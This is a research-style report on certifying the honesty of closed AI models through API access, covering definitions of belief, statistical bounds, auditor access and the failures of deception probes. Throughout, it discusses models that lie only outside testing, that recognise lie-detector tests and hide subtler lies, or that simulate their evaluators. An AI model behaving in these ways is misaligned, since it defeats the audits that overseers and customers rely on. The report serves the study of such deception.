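# Can the honesty of closed AI models be certified without access to their internals?

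## What an honesty certificate would claim and what an API reveals

Large language models are AI systems that learn from text to answer questions, write code and draft documents. The companies that build the strongest ones mostly keep them closed, running them on their own machines and selling access through an API (application programming interface) that takes in a customer's text and sends text back. One current example is GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as the company's frontier model for the hardest projects. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, dates its release to 17 November 2026.

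Suppose a firm sends such a model two hundred delivery records and asks for a report on a supplier. The report includes the sentence "The supplier made no late deliveries in 2025." The firm's buyer has no time to reread the records and wants to know whether the model believes what it wrote. She can ask it, but the reply will be more text from the same source. An honesty certificate would give her an attested claim that a named model, within a stated scope, asserts only what it believes, along with an error rate and the evidence. The most ambitious kind of certificate would use evidence from the model's internal states.

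The literature has no settled name for such a document, so this report uses "honesty certificate" as a working term. It also uses the working terms "sampling divergence" and "grounded-honesty test". Sampling divergence is how much repeated answers differ, either under one prompt or between two conditions. A grounded-honesty test compares a statement with a belief the tester elicited beforehand or with a record the tester supplied.

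### Honesty without truth, and truth without honesty

A model is honest if it asserts only what it believes, and truthful if it asserts only what is true. Suppose a model misreads a date column, concludes that every delivery arrived on time, and reports this. The report is false, but the model is honest. Now suppose the model finds three entries it takes for late deliveries, but still reports that every delivery arrived on time because the prompt hinted that the client wanted a clean report. Even if the three entries turn out to be clerical errors and the report is true, the model lied, because it believed the report was false. Checking only whether the reports are true would therefore reject the honest one and accept the lie.

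*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) defines a system as honest if it believes every statement it makes, truthful if every statement it makes is true, and "undeluded" if everything it believes is true. An honest, undeluded system is therefore truthful, but an honest system with false beliefs can make false statements. A system that never states anything also counts as honest, so a certificate that ignored how often a model declines to answer would reward models for not answering.

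Unlike the definition above, theirs does not require the system to believe anything. They define an AI lie as a falsehood selected because it benefits the speaker, with little or no pressure towards truth. They chose this definition because they doubted that one could ascribe beliefs to the systems of 2021. What it would mean for a language model to believe something is still disputed, but a certificate of honesty requires the concept of belief, so the belief-based definition is the one that matters for the buyer's question. Most experiments on the subject do not also require an intention to deceive.

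Honesty in this sense is also narrower than a buyer might hope. A report that dwelt on the supplier's excellent packaging and never mentioned punctuality could mislead the buyer even if the model believed every sentence. Evans and colleagues treat avoiding misleading truths separately, as part of "broad" truthfulness, which they consider too vague for a precise standard.

### The parts of a certificate

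A usable certificate for the supplier report might cover a named, frozen version of the model summarising English documents from its prompt, at high reasoning effort and without tools. It would state that under these conditions the model asserts something it believes false in fewer than one in a thousand factual statements, at 95% confidence, and that an independent laboratory reached this figure by a published method. This specifies the model version, claim, scope, error rate, evidence and issuer. If the version were missing, the provider could replace the model and keep the certificate. If the scope were missing, a buyer might assume that tests on document summaries also cover sales conversations or other reasoning settings.

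If the model lied in one statement per thousand, the chance of finding no lies in 3,000 independent statements would be about 5% (0.999 to the power 3,000). A clean run of 3,000 would therefore support a claim that the model lies less often than that, provided the laboratory could recognise every lie. Rojas gives GPT-6.2 Astra's price as $40 per million output tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). At 2,000 tokens an answer, including hidden reasoning, 3,000 answers would cost about $240, but buying them would not enable the laboratory to tell which statements the model disbelieved.

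*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of auditor, any of which might issue an honesty certificate. Internal auditors work for the company under audit, the company hires external auditors, and third-party auditors, such as regulators or journalists, are independent of it. An internal auditor at an AI company could have full access to the model but has an obvious interest in the result. A third-party auditor lacks that interest but often has only the access a customer has.

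Cen and Alur also propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test, a statistical procedure for deciding whether the evidence is strong enough to overturn a starting hypothesis. They compare that hypothesis to a legal presumption, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to defeat it. If the auditor presumes the model honest, weak tests will rarely overturn the presumption, and many models will be certified. For a certificate to be worth having, the auditor would need to presume the model dishonest and make the provider supply evidence against that. This standard is much harder to meet when nobody can see what the model believes.

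### An early proposal and its authors' doubts

The idea goes back at least to 2021, when Evans and colleagues suggested an "honesty certification" procedure. They thought that the honesty of an arbitrary AI system would be very difficult to evaluate, but that some types of system might be easier to identify as honest, and a scheme could certify only those. The scheme might also check whether the developer had followed good practice for promoting honesty.

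Evans and colleagues have doubts about arbitrary systems, first because a developer who wanted a system that could lie without penalty could make it as hard to interpret as possible, perhaps so hard that the concept of "belief" barely applies to it. This can also happen unintentionally, because training that rewards lying can favour systems that evade the honesty checks. Better transparency tools might one day overcome this problem, though Evans and colleagues called that "far from guaranteed".

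Restricting certification to legible systems could be expensive and rule out many designs, so few developers might take part. Certifiers would also need to establish clearly who is speaking. Evans and colleagues imagine a company spokesperson who sincerely repeats something that her colleagues know to be false. The company has arguably lied, even though she has not. In 2021 this was an analogy for future networks of AI systems. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, the company now trains GPT-6 Astra to divide work among subagents that run in parallel. If the supplier report were produced this way, the model that wrote the final sentence might believe it only because a subagent misreported the records.

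Honesty standards also have a loophole. A system pressured to say something false under a strict honesty rule can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood. Evans and colleagues call this strategic delusion, and they point out that a developer could induce it on purpose, even switching beliefs on and off as needed. Such a system would pass even a perfect lie detector test. For these reasons, they preferred truthfulness standards, which an adjudicator can check against the facts without determining what the system believes. They saw honesty certification as one possible part of a wider scheme.

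That preference makes sense for claims that somebody can check. It helps the buyer less, because checking the sentence about late deliveries means doing the work she bought the model for. Evidence of honesty would be most useful where checking is slow, expensive or impossible.

### Three levels of access

An auditor's access to a model limits how good the evidence can be. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading the returned text. Grey-box access adds some further access, such as to the probabilities the model gave to each token, its full reasoning text, or fine-tuning (training the model further on the auditor's own examples). White-box access lets an auditor read and alter the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training, and its activations, which are the numbers the network computes at each layer as it processes each text.

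Cen and Alur argue that auditors should get black-box access at the very least, because it protects trade secrets, costs little, and doesn't depend on how the system works inside, so the same audit still works if the developer changes how the system is trained. Their case study is a New York City law that requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The argument is strong there, because a tool's decisions show whether it disadvantages a group. Honesty, however, is a relation between an output and something inside the model, and black-box access shows only the output. An auditor with only that access has to rely on behavioural proxies, which are measures taken from outputs and used as signs of what the model believes. Cen and Alur acknowledge that black-box access is not sufficient in every context, and they mention log probabilities (the logarithms of the token probabilities) as a useful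 addition.

The most direct white-box method is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to detect a property from a model's activations. They label cases as honest or deceptive, train the classifier to tell the two apart by their activations, and then test it on new cases. The classifier outputs a score, whose reliability depends on how accurate the labels are and how closely the new cases resemble the training cases.

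It is hard to label a model's statements as lies, because nobody can look up which statements an ordinary model disbelieves. One remedy is to use a model organism, which is a model that researchers deliberately train to show a known fault, such as lying about a particular subject, so that they can test detection methods on it. The term comes from biology, where fruit flies and mice stand in for other species. As in biology, the stand-in may differ from the real case in a way that matters.

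### How to read a lie detector's score

Studies in this field report several metrics, which measure different things. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest answer. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. AUROC doesn't determine the score above which an answer should count as a lie.

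Once someone has drawn that line, the false-positive rate is the share of honest answers that the detector flags as lies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies the detector catches and the share of honest answers it clears, so 0.5 is again chance. Averaging the two keeps a detector from scoring well just by calling every answer honest. If 95 answers in 100 are honest, such a detector is right 95% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 0.5.

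A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many lies when few false alarms are allowed. If the scores for lies and for honest answers follow two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 catches only half the lies at a false-positive rate of 1%. When lies are rare, false alarms can also outnumber correct flags. If 100 of 10,000 answers are lies, a detector that catches 95% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest answers will flag 95 lies and 495 honest answers, so about five flags in six are false alarms. A buyer could therefore learn very little about any particular report from a certificate that quoted only "95% balanced accuracy".

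### What OpenAI returns to an ordinary customer

The table shows what a paying customer of OpenAI's API could get, according to documentation current between 24 October and 25 November 2026. Anthropic, Google and xAI set their own terms, so anyone certifying one of their models would need to make an equivalent table for it.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|
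| Answer text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Token probabilities | No, if the GPT-6 rule carries over | No | Yes |
| Reasoning | Raw text withheld; summary on request | Raw text withheld; summary only if the model supports it | None produced |
| Sampling controls | No, if the GPT-6 rule carries over | No | Yes |
| Fixed version | Undated name in OpenAI's examples | One undated name | Undated name; OpenAI altered the model on 25 September |

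The rule concerns reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model deliberates before it answers. OpenAI tells developers to drop token probabilities and the controls "temperature" and "top_p", which set how randomly each token is chosen, whenever reasoning effort is not "none". GPT-6 Astra has no "none" setting, and OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) confirms that the model supports neither the probabilities nor the controls. GPT-6.2 Astra also rejects "none", so the same restriction probably applies. GPT-6 Luna, a small and cheap model, accepts it. An auditor can therefore get token probabilities from Luna only with its reasoning switched off, and would then be certifying a mode that customers with hard problems are unlikely to use.

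A model writes reasoning text, or chain of thought, for itself before it answers. OpenAI states in its guide to reasoning models that it does not expose this text. Customers pay for it, can see how many tokens it took, and can carry it forward to the next request in encrypted form. The API returns a summary on request, though some organisations must first verify their identity, and readers cannot see what the summary leaves out. From GPT-6.2 on, the API also discards earlier reasoning if the customer has edited or inserted anything in the conversation before that reasoning. OpenAI describes such removals as a safeguard against distillation, the copying of a model's abilities by training another on its outputs. The rule also hinders auditors who want to change one earlier fact and observe how the same line of reasoning continues.

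The lack of fixed versions is the least conspicuous problem in the table and possibly the most damaging for a certificate. According to OpenAI's model page, *GPT-6 Astra*, snapshots let customers lock in one version so that its behaviour stays consistent, but the only snapshot on offer is the undated name "gpt-6-astra". The page also rules out fine-tuning. The model behind an undated name may never change, but if it does, customers have little evidence of it. On 25 September OpenAI repaired a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna handle images, kept both names, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. The name "chat-latest" is designed to move to new models, and did so in June, August and October. By the middle of August, a certificate issued for "chat-latest" in July would no longer have described the model behind that name.

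OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that the company's open-weight gpt-oss models, by contrast, give developers the raw reasoning, partly for safety research. Anyone who downloads the weights can read the activations too. An auditor could train a probe on gpt-oss as a surrogate model, an open model that researchers study in place of a closed one. But to say anything about the supplier report, the auditor would also have to show that what holds for gpt-oss holds for GPT-6.2 Astra, and the API returns no activations for checking this.

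## What outputs alone can establish about belief

An auditor who sees only a model's outputs can count its errors, find contradictions and identify prompts that change its answers. It is harder to determine whether these results show that the model believes what it writes, and that depends on which hypotheses the tests can distinguish.

### When two hypotheses predict the same answers

In the supplier example, one model (the misreader) misreads the dates, and the other (the flatterer) hides three late deliveries to please the client. If a laboratory gives both models the same records and the same hint about a clean report, both report that every delivery arrived on time, so this test cannot show which model is which. Without the hint, the flatterer reports three late deliveries and the misreader still reports none, so the laboratory can tell them apart.

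The general argument assumes that the auditor sees only the model's outputs, and only under some test regime, meaning a set of prompts, settings and rules for follow-up questions. It also assumes that at least two hypotheses that disagree about the model's honesty give every possible set of results the same probability under that regime. If so, no result can favour one of these hypotheses over the other, however the auditor scores it.

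Let E be the regime and D any set of results it could produce. Hypotheses H₁ and H₂ are indistinguishable under E if P(D | H₁, E) = P(D | H₂, E) for every D. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of these probabilities. For indistinguishable hypotheses the ratio is always 1, so no results from E can change the odds.

Suppose an auditor is 90% confident that a model is honest and gives the other 10% to the hypothesis that it lies, but never under test conditions. Seeing 3,000 honest answers in testing should leave those probabilities unchanged. It would almost rule out the hypothesis that the model lies at random in 1% of its statements, since such a model would have less than a one in a trillion chance of giving 3,000 honest answers in a row. Behavioural tests are therefore very good at ruling out models that lie carelessly, but useless against models that never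 lie during a test.

The premise most open to challenge is that such a pair of hypotheses exists and deserves attention. For any finite test, somebody can invent a hypothesis that agrees with honesty inside the test and departs from it outside. The same is true when testing a kettle, but that hypothesis can be ignored because nothing in a kettle could respond to an inspector. A language model can respond to almost any feature of its prompt, possibly including signs that it is being tested. The hypothesis therefore deserves some weight, but an auditor can't determine how much from the test. Anyone who issues a certificate based on behaviour should state what weight they assumed.

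If the two hypotheses predict different outputs somewhere outside the test, a wider test can separate them, as removing the hint did. But if a flatterer kept up its pretense under every prompt anyone could write, no test of outputs could separate it from the misreader. Whether the auditor would then be missing a fact depends on what a belief is.

### What 3,000 clean answers buy

If n independent statements contain no lies, the laboratory can be 95% confident that the lie rate is below roughly 3/n, which gives the bound of 0.1% for 3,000 statements. One lie among the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.16%, and the laboratory would then need a total of about 4,700 statements, with no further lies, to bring it back to 0.1%.

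The statements can easily fail to be independent. If the 3,000 statements come from 300 reports, and a model that lies in a report lies throughout it, the laboratory has only 300 independent observations and a bound of 1%.

If the laboratory recognises only half of the lies, finding none in 3,000 independent statements supports an upper bound of 0.2% on the rate of lying. If it recognises one in ten, the bound is 1%. If it does not know what share it recognises, the result gives no useful bound on lying, though it may still give one on false statements.

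Even with perfect recognition, the bound covers only the kind of prompt that the laboratory sampled. Suppose the model lies whenever a prompt hints at the answer the client wants. If one prompt in fifty contains such a hint in real use, but none of the laboratory's prompts did, the real lie rate would be 2%, twenty times the certified maximum. Sampling from real customer traffic would correct the average, but the average may be of little use to a particular customer. If only one prompt in 10,000 contains the hint, a sample of 3,000 will miss it about 74% of the time. Even if the laboratory measured the average of 0.01% accurately, a firm whose standard template includes the hint would get a lie every time.

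### A theorem about training

The 2021 proposal for honesty certification suggested checking whether developers followed good practice when training a model. Such a check might help fill gaps left by tests, but a result in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) limits what it could show.

Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its developers cannot observe. Friedl and colleagues represent both the world and the system's beliefs about it as causal diagrams, in which arrows connect causes to effects. They define an honest answer as the one the system considers most probable given what it has observed. Developers cannot see the system's beliefs, so instead of rewarding honesty directly, they can reward only answers that their evaluator, human or automatic,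 judges to be true.

In one example from Friedl and colleagues, a system learns to judge whether code is correct from examples that a human engineer has labeled, all of them accurately. The system could learn to predict whether the code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say, and either policy would score perfectly in training. The two policies give different answers when the code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. A system that predicts her answer will call that code correct even if it has detected the bug. They call such a system an evaluation simulator.

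Their impossibility theorem covers an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. It assumes that the training method doesn't favor any of the systems that perform optimally under the training conditions over the others. Training may then produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system. A companion theorem, which needs some further technical conditions, covers an evaluator that makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict. Every fully capable system is then an evaluation simulator. The companion theorem is arguably more worrying in practice, since human graders do make predictable mistakes.

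Despite its name, the impossibility theorem shows only that training *may* go wrong, not how often it does. It would not apply to a method that favoured honest systems over equally successful simulators, and Friedl and colleagues suggest that future work might use interpretability to provide feedback. Their model also makes some assumptions that help the developers, such as that they and the system divide the world into the same variables, so that every question has a clear meaning for both.

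The theorem is about training and does not rule out a test that can tell an honest system from a simulator. A tester who knew about the subtle bug could tell them apart with one question. But a tester who knew no more than the engineer would mark the simulator right and the honest system wrong. So a developer cannot earn an honesty certificate just by showing that its training feedback was accurate, and outside testers are most useful when they know answers that the developer's graders did not.

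### What counts as a belief

On a dispositional account, believing that a supplier delivered on time means being disposed to speak and act accordingly, for example by recommending renewal of its contract. Behaviour is then direct evidence of belief, though any test sees only a sample of it. On a representational account, a belief is an internal state that represents something as true, and behaviour is only indirect evidence that the state exists. The two accounts disagree about a model that flatters so thoroughly that it would speak and act in every possible situation as though the deliveries had been punctual. A dispositionalist has little reason to say that this model secretly believes otherwise, but a representationalist could still find a record of three late deliveries inside it.

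Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind, lean towards a dispositional view of belief in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they hold that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as having that belief. They think an explicit internal representation is perhaps enough for belief, but isn't necessary.

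It is still hard for an auditor to infer a model's beliefs from its outputs, because beliefs produce actions only in combination with desires. We can often work out what an animal believes because we have a good idea of what it wants, such as food or safety. With a language model, we are unsure of both its beliefs and its desires. If it says that deliveries are punctual, it could believe this and want to inform the user, or it could believe that deliveries are late and want to please the user.

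People also reveal their beliefs through actions that contradict their words. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, point out that we can infer what someone expects of the stock market from how she invests, even if she never says it. A chatbot that contradicts itself gives us only two pieces of text, and it isn't obvious which of them expresses the belief. Clever prompting can't solve this problem, because a request for the model's real opinion is just more context for it to respond to. Models that use tools give an auditor actions to compare with their words, which is one reason Smith and colleagues think such models may be better subjects for this research.

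Levinstein and Herrmann are closer to the representational side. They borrow three conditions for an internal pattern to count as a representation. It must carry information about the thing represented, the system must use it, and it must be capable of being wrong. They illustrate the second condition with a forecaster who predicts stocks accurately by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The accurate predictions aren't the uncle's beliefs, because he doesn't use them to invest. An evaluator who sees only the text returned by an API can't directly check any of the three conditions.

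They also reject the argument that language models can't have beliefs because they only predict text. An investor may care only about profit and still need accurate beliefs about companies. Similarly, tracking what is true might help a model predict text. They think whether a given model does so is largely an empirical question.

An auditor's choice of account of belief affects whether they judge a false sentence to be a lie, most often in role-play. Smith and colleagues describe a scenario in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro plays a guard who knows that someone has breached a secret facility. In character, Gemini assures the President that the documents are safe and describes its posture and steady voice. When they told Gemini that it could stop role-playing, it almost always went back to describing itself as Gemini. A dispositionalist can conclude from this that Gemini never believed it was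 a guard and was no more lying than an actor is.

The researchers got a different result when they told Gemini that it was Qwen, another AI model. Gemini then claimed to be Qwen, and they found it very hard to get it to drop the claim under normal circumstances. They think the prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself. Obedience to instructions seems a worse explanation, because telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. If they are right, "I am Qwen" was false but honest. A representationalist would still want to know whether an internal state standing for "I am Gemini" was active, which can't be determined from the outputs alone.

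An honesty certificate needs a rule about which sentences count as assertions, and neither account of belief includes one. Suppose a customer asks for a sarcastic review and the model writes "Wonderful, another parcel only three weeks late." Under both accounts, the model can believe that the service was bad. The sentence is literally false, but it is not a lie, because the model is not asserting that the delay was wonderful.

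A trained reflex is harder to interpret from outputs alone. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice. The model may know that these answers are wrong. It may believe that the right answer changes when Alice asks. Or it may produce the wrong answer without any belief about it, as an opossum plays dead. All three would look the same in an ordinary transcript. A representationalist would look inside the model for a correct answer that it computes and then overrides.

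A dispositionalist would vary the circumstances and see whether the behaviour changes. Suppose a dog has learned to whine at the door as if it needed to go out. If it keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, habit is a better explanation than cunning. An auditor could similarly tell the model that Alice already has the answer sheet. If the model kept giving her wrong answers that could no longer fool her, this would be evidence, though not conclusive, of a reflex rather than an attempt to deceive.

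### Why testing a lie detector requires known lies

Measuring how many lies a detector catches requires known lies to test it on. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers currently lack examples of deception they can label with enough confidence.

A common procedure is to ask a model a question in a neutral setting, treat the answer as its belief, and then put the model under pressure and label any contradictory answer a lie. This assumes that the belief stayed the same when the setting changed, but the Qwen experiment suggests that it may not have. Further questioning under pressure doesn't solve the problem. Consistent answers to rephrased questions are usually good evidence of what a model believes, but a model that is keeping up a lie will also try to be consistent.

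*Did you lie?*, by Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a form of circularity in building test cases for lie detectors, and credits the point to Smith and colleagues. Proving that a model holds a belief it denies is already a kind of lie detection. Test cases can therefore include only lies that some existing method can expose, and those may be easier to catch than the lies that matter.

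Outputs can sometimes provide evidence of a belief that a model denies, because the belief may show in a different task. Cooney and colleagues trained models to believe that the user is a woman, or a man, and to deny knowing the user's gender. When a user asked one of these models directly, it said it had no such information. But when she asked it to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it wrote *je suis allée*, with the feminine ending. The models built on the stronger of the two base models made the trained assumption in 78% of such unfamiliar tasks. This is decent evidence of a belief, and it lets researchers test whether a detector flags the denial. However, the test covers only lies about beliefs that show in the model's other outputs.

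Smith and colleagues went through several other ways out and found none sufficient:

- Researchers can label a case as deceptive when the model's chain of thought states a plan to deceive. These labels are fairly reliable, but the method counts any unwritten deception as honest, so the detector may learn only to recognise written plans.
- Researchers can train a belief into a model using documents about a fictional world in which some claim is true. They then have to check whether the model came to believe it, with the same methods they would use for any other belief. Sometimes it hasn't, especially if the claim is implausible.
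- Researchers can look for deception in ordinary use, where models do things as well as say them. Such cases have more possible innocent explanations, which makes them at least as hard to label.

This difficulty remains even when the weights are open. An auditor who can read activations has more evidence, but she still needs statements she knows to be lies to measure how often her detector is right. An auditor who detects lies by asking follow-up questions through an API needs them too. Researchers have not solved this problem for open models, and closed access makes it harder.

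Cooney and colleagues sort the evidence for belief into behaviour, readings of the model's internals, and how someone instilled the belief, and they don't claim that any one of these is sufficient by itself. A customer with only an API can observe behaviour. She also has some control over how a belief is instilled, since she can put a record in the prompt and assume that the model believes what it has just read. That assumption is reasonable for mundane, plausible facts such as delivery dates, but much less so for surprising ones, which the model may treat as fiction.

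### From a detector to a claim about belief

Suppose a developer wants to claim there is less than a 5% probability that its model believes it has a certain goal, such as copying itself out of the developer's control. Nobody can verify this directly, so the developer would need a structured argument. Cooney and colleagues sketch one as a chain of claims, each supported by evidence or a stated assumption.

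Much of the evidence would come from a contest. A red team builds test cases in which some of the models lie about what they believe, and a blue team tries to catch the lies with a detector that doesn't raise too many false alarms. The contest gives an estimate of how often the detector misses a lie. The developer then asks its own model about the goal, runs the detector on the model's denial, and argues that the same miss rate applies to that denial.

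A rough calculation shows how accurate the detector would have to be. Suppose that before the test there is a 20% chance that the model believes it has the goal and will deny it, and that the detector wrongly flags 5% of honest denials. If the model denies the goal and the detector doesn't flag the denial, the probability that the model is lying falls below 5% only if the detector misses fewer than one in five lies. If the starting probability is 50%, the detector must miss fewer than one in twenty. People will disagree about the starting probability, and the contest can't resolve that disagreement.

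Cooney and colleagues identify three gaps in the argument. The first is the circularity already described. The red team must prove that its models are lying, which restricts it to lies that somebody can expose. Second, a capable model might recognise that a lie detector is being tested, lie clumsily during the test, and save its subtler lies for real use. Third, red teams have far less computing power and data than the companies that train the strongest models, so real training might produce lies that are harder to detect than any the red team can create.

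Each of these gaps makes the detector look better than it is, so the certificate would be too favourable. More test cases of the same kind would reduce the statistical error in the miss rate but not this bias. Cooney and colleagues do not expect that anyone can currently make the argument with high confidence, and they are unsure whether a fully satisfactory version is possible.

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector can serve as one auditing tool among many. Such a detector is useful even if it picks up only something that tends to accompany lying, such as general misbehaviour, because the auditor can investigate further. The strong hope is that a detector can support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. After testing four detectors, they conclude that the strong hope is well out of reach for current methods, while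 the weak one remains plausible. An honesty certificate needs a detector that fulfils the strong hope. One that fulfils only the weak hope can give an auditor a reason to withhold a certificate if it flags a problem, but little reason to issue one if it doesn't.

### Certifying conduct instead

A certificate may therefore not need to mention belief at all. A behaviour certificate would state only how often a model does something observable under stated conditions, such as making a claim that the records contradict. Smith and colleagues say a purely behavioural approach might be more fruitful than trying to detect deception directly. In a related argument for the weak hope, Cooney and colleagues say that we ultimately want to prevent harmful behaviour, whatever the model believes. They add that a model could have a bad goal without being aware of it, in which case its denial would be honest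 but useless.

For the supplier report, this position is strong. A laboratory could check 3,000 statements against delivery records and certify that the model gets fewer than one in a thousand wrong on documents of this kind. That would probably serve the buyer better than an honesty certificate, since it protects her if the model misreads the records as well as if it lies. The same is true of other work where someone can tell a good output from a bad one, even if checking is slow and expensive. Laboratories can run code against tests, compare translations with a professional's, and look for bias in hiring recommendations. In each case the laboratory checks a sample once, and customers rely on the result.

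Behaviour certificates also avoid part of the identifiability problem. A thorough flatterer and a misreader that produce the same text everywhere deserve the same behaviour certificate, so the laboratory doesn't need to tell them apart. The rest of the problem remains, because a model that behaves well under test and badly elsewhere will pass, just as it would pass a behavioural test of honesty.

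They are also much less useful when nobody can check even a sample of the answers, as with research results that no available expert can assess or a model's statements about its own goals. Rare but serious misconduct is another problem. Cooney and colleagues note that a single dangerous action may be hard to distinguish from a mistake that is unlikely to recur, whereas evidence that the model also held a harmful goal would be a stronger reason to expect more harm. A bank that wants accurate summaries of loan files can therefore do without any claim about belief, but a developer deciding whether to give a model unsupervised control of its computer systems has a much stronger reason to want one.

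## What readings of internal states show on open models

An auditor who can read a model's activations may find signs of a belief that can't be seen in the model's text. Researchers can test this on open models such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, whose weights anyone can download. Their results indicate how good an honesty certificate could be with full access, and therefore how much an auditor loses with only API access.

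### How a linear deception probe works

The standard method comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers start with simple factual statements and two instructions. One tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive one. The researchers insert every statement after each instruction, as though the model had written it.

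They then ignore the last five tokens of each statement. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) give the example of a sentence about the blue whale that is cut off before the word "largest" or "smallest" makes it true or false. The remaining text is the same after both instructions, so any consistent difference in the activations must come from the instruction.

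At each remaining token, the researchers record the activations at one layer of the network as a list of several thousand numbers, x. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, finds a weight for each number so that the score, w · x + b, tends to be high after the deceptive instruction and low after the honest one. The probe is called linear because its score is a weighted sum. The weights w define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score measures how far the activations lie along it.

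To score a new answer, the researchers average the probe's scores over the answer's tokens. They set the threshold so that only 1% of the model's answers to ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public collection, score above it. If the ordinary answers are honest, this gives a false-positive rate of 1%.

An auditor of the supplier report would run the report through the model, average the scores over the sentence about late deliveries, and flag the sentence if the average exceeded the threshold. The training labels record which instruction the model received, not whether it lied. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore don't need to find confirmed lies for training, but they must assume that a model told to deceive has similar activations to one that deceives for its own reasons.

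### A mistake in the threshold

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a false-positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores across all ordinary answers. The method as described would first average the scores within each answer, then set the threshold at the value that 1% of those averages exceed. When Cooney and colleagues corrected this, the probe caught 73.2% of lies on a set of role-playing scenarios, down from 96%. The correction must have raised the threshold, so the original threshold was flagging more than 1% of ordinary answers.

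The mistake did not affect the probe's AUROC, but a certificate must include an error rate, which depends on the threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that small choices, such as which layer to read, could greatly change the share of lies the probe catches.

A threshold can also fail when the kind of text changes. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) tested a similar probe on cases where Llama 3.3 70B denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although it had been shown to know it. The probe generally scored these lies higher than honest answers to the same sort of question, with an AUROC of 0.936. But all 139 lies fell below a threshold set on Alpaca answers, so the probe flagged none of them.

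An auditor who has honest answers for each kind of text could set a separate threshold for each. When Al Zami and colleagues did this, allowing a 1% false alarm rate on each test set, none of the six detectors they compared caught more than 47% of the lies on any of four open models.

### What a flag or a clean result is worth

If a model lies in 100 of 100,000 replies, a probe that catches 73% of lies with a 1% false-positive rate will flag 73 lies and 999 of the 99,900 honest replies. A flagged reply is therefore a lie about 7% of the time. Of the 98,928 replies that the probe doesn't flag, 27 are lies, so a clean result lowers the chance of a lie from 0.1% to about 0.03%.

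| Share of lies caught | Chance that a flagged reply is a lie | Chance that an unflagged reply is a lie |
|---|---|---|
| 96%, as first reported | 8.8% | 0.004% |
| 73%, after the correction | 6.8% | 0.03% |
| 47%, the best result in Al Zami and colleagues' strict test | 4.5% | 0.05% |

The correction barely changes what a flag means, because most flags are false alarms with or without it. But it makes a clean result, which a certificate relies on, almost seven times less reassuring.

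Certifying the overall rate of lying is even harder. If the model never lied, the corrected probe would flag 1% of its replies, and if it lied once in 1,000 replies, the probe would flag 1.07%. With enough replies an auditor could measure that difference, but only if she knew the false-positive rate very precisely. If that rate were 1.1% on supplier reports rather than the 1% measured on Alpaca, the probe would flag 1.1% of an honest model's replies, more than the 1.07% she would expect from a model that lied once in 1,000.

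The probe would still help an investigator. She could find 73 of the 100 lies by checking the 1,072 flagged replies instead of all 100,000, assuming she could recognise them. This fits the weak hope that Cooney and colleagues describe, in which a detector is one auditing tool among several.

These calculations also assume that the probe detects real lies as often as lies in role-playing scenarios. That may be optimistic, since the same kind of probe performed close to chance on models that Cooney and colleagues trained to lie about verified beliefs.

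### Signals that can pass for dishonesty

A probe can separate honest from deceptive examples using any difference between them. Natarajan and colleagues found that a probe trained with the original pair of instructions flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. In another scenario they describe, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company's reputation, even by downplaying information. When an airline executive asked about the 737 MAX, the model answered truthfully, and the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

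von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested a similar explanation more directly. They asked a model simple questions, such as "What is 7 + 6?", and told it to put its answer in square brackets. They then compared a correct answer that broke the formatting rule, "(13)", with a wrong answer that followed it, "[11]". On Llama 3.3 70B, their copy of the Goldowsky-Dill probe had an AUROC of 0.170, so it usually scored the correct answer as the more dishonest one. Eight of the nine versions of earlier probes that they tested did worse than chance. The ninth did well here but scored 0 on another of their tests. It seems likely that the probes were partly detecting disobedience, which would also explain the Boeing result.

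A similar check used false answers from models told to play characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and true answers from the same models as ordinary assistants. The copy of the Goldowsky-Dill probe had an AUROC of 0.862 when each answer followed its own prompt, but only 0.438 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

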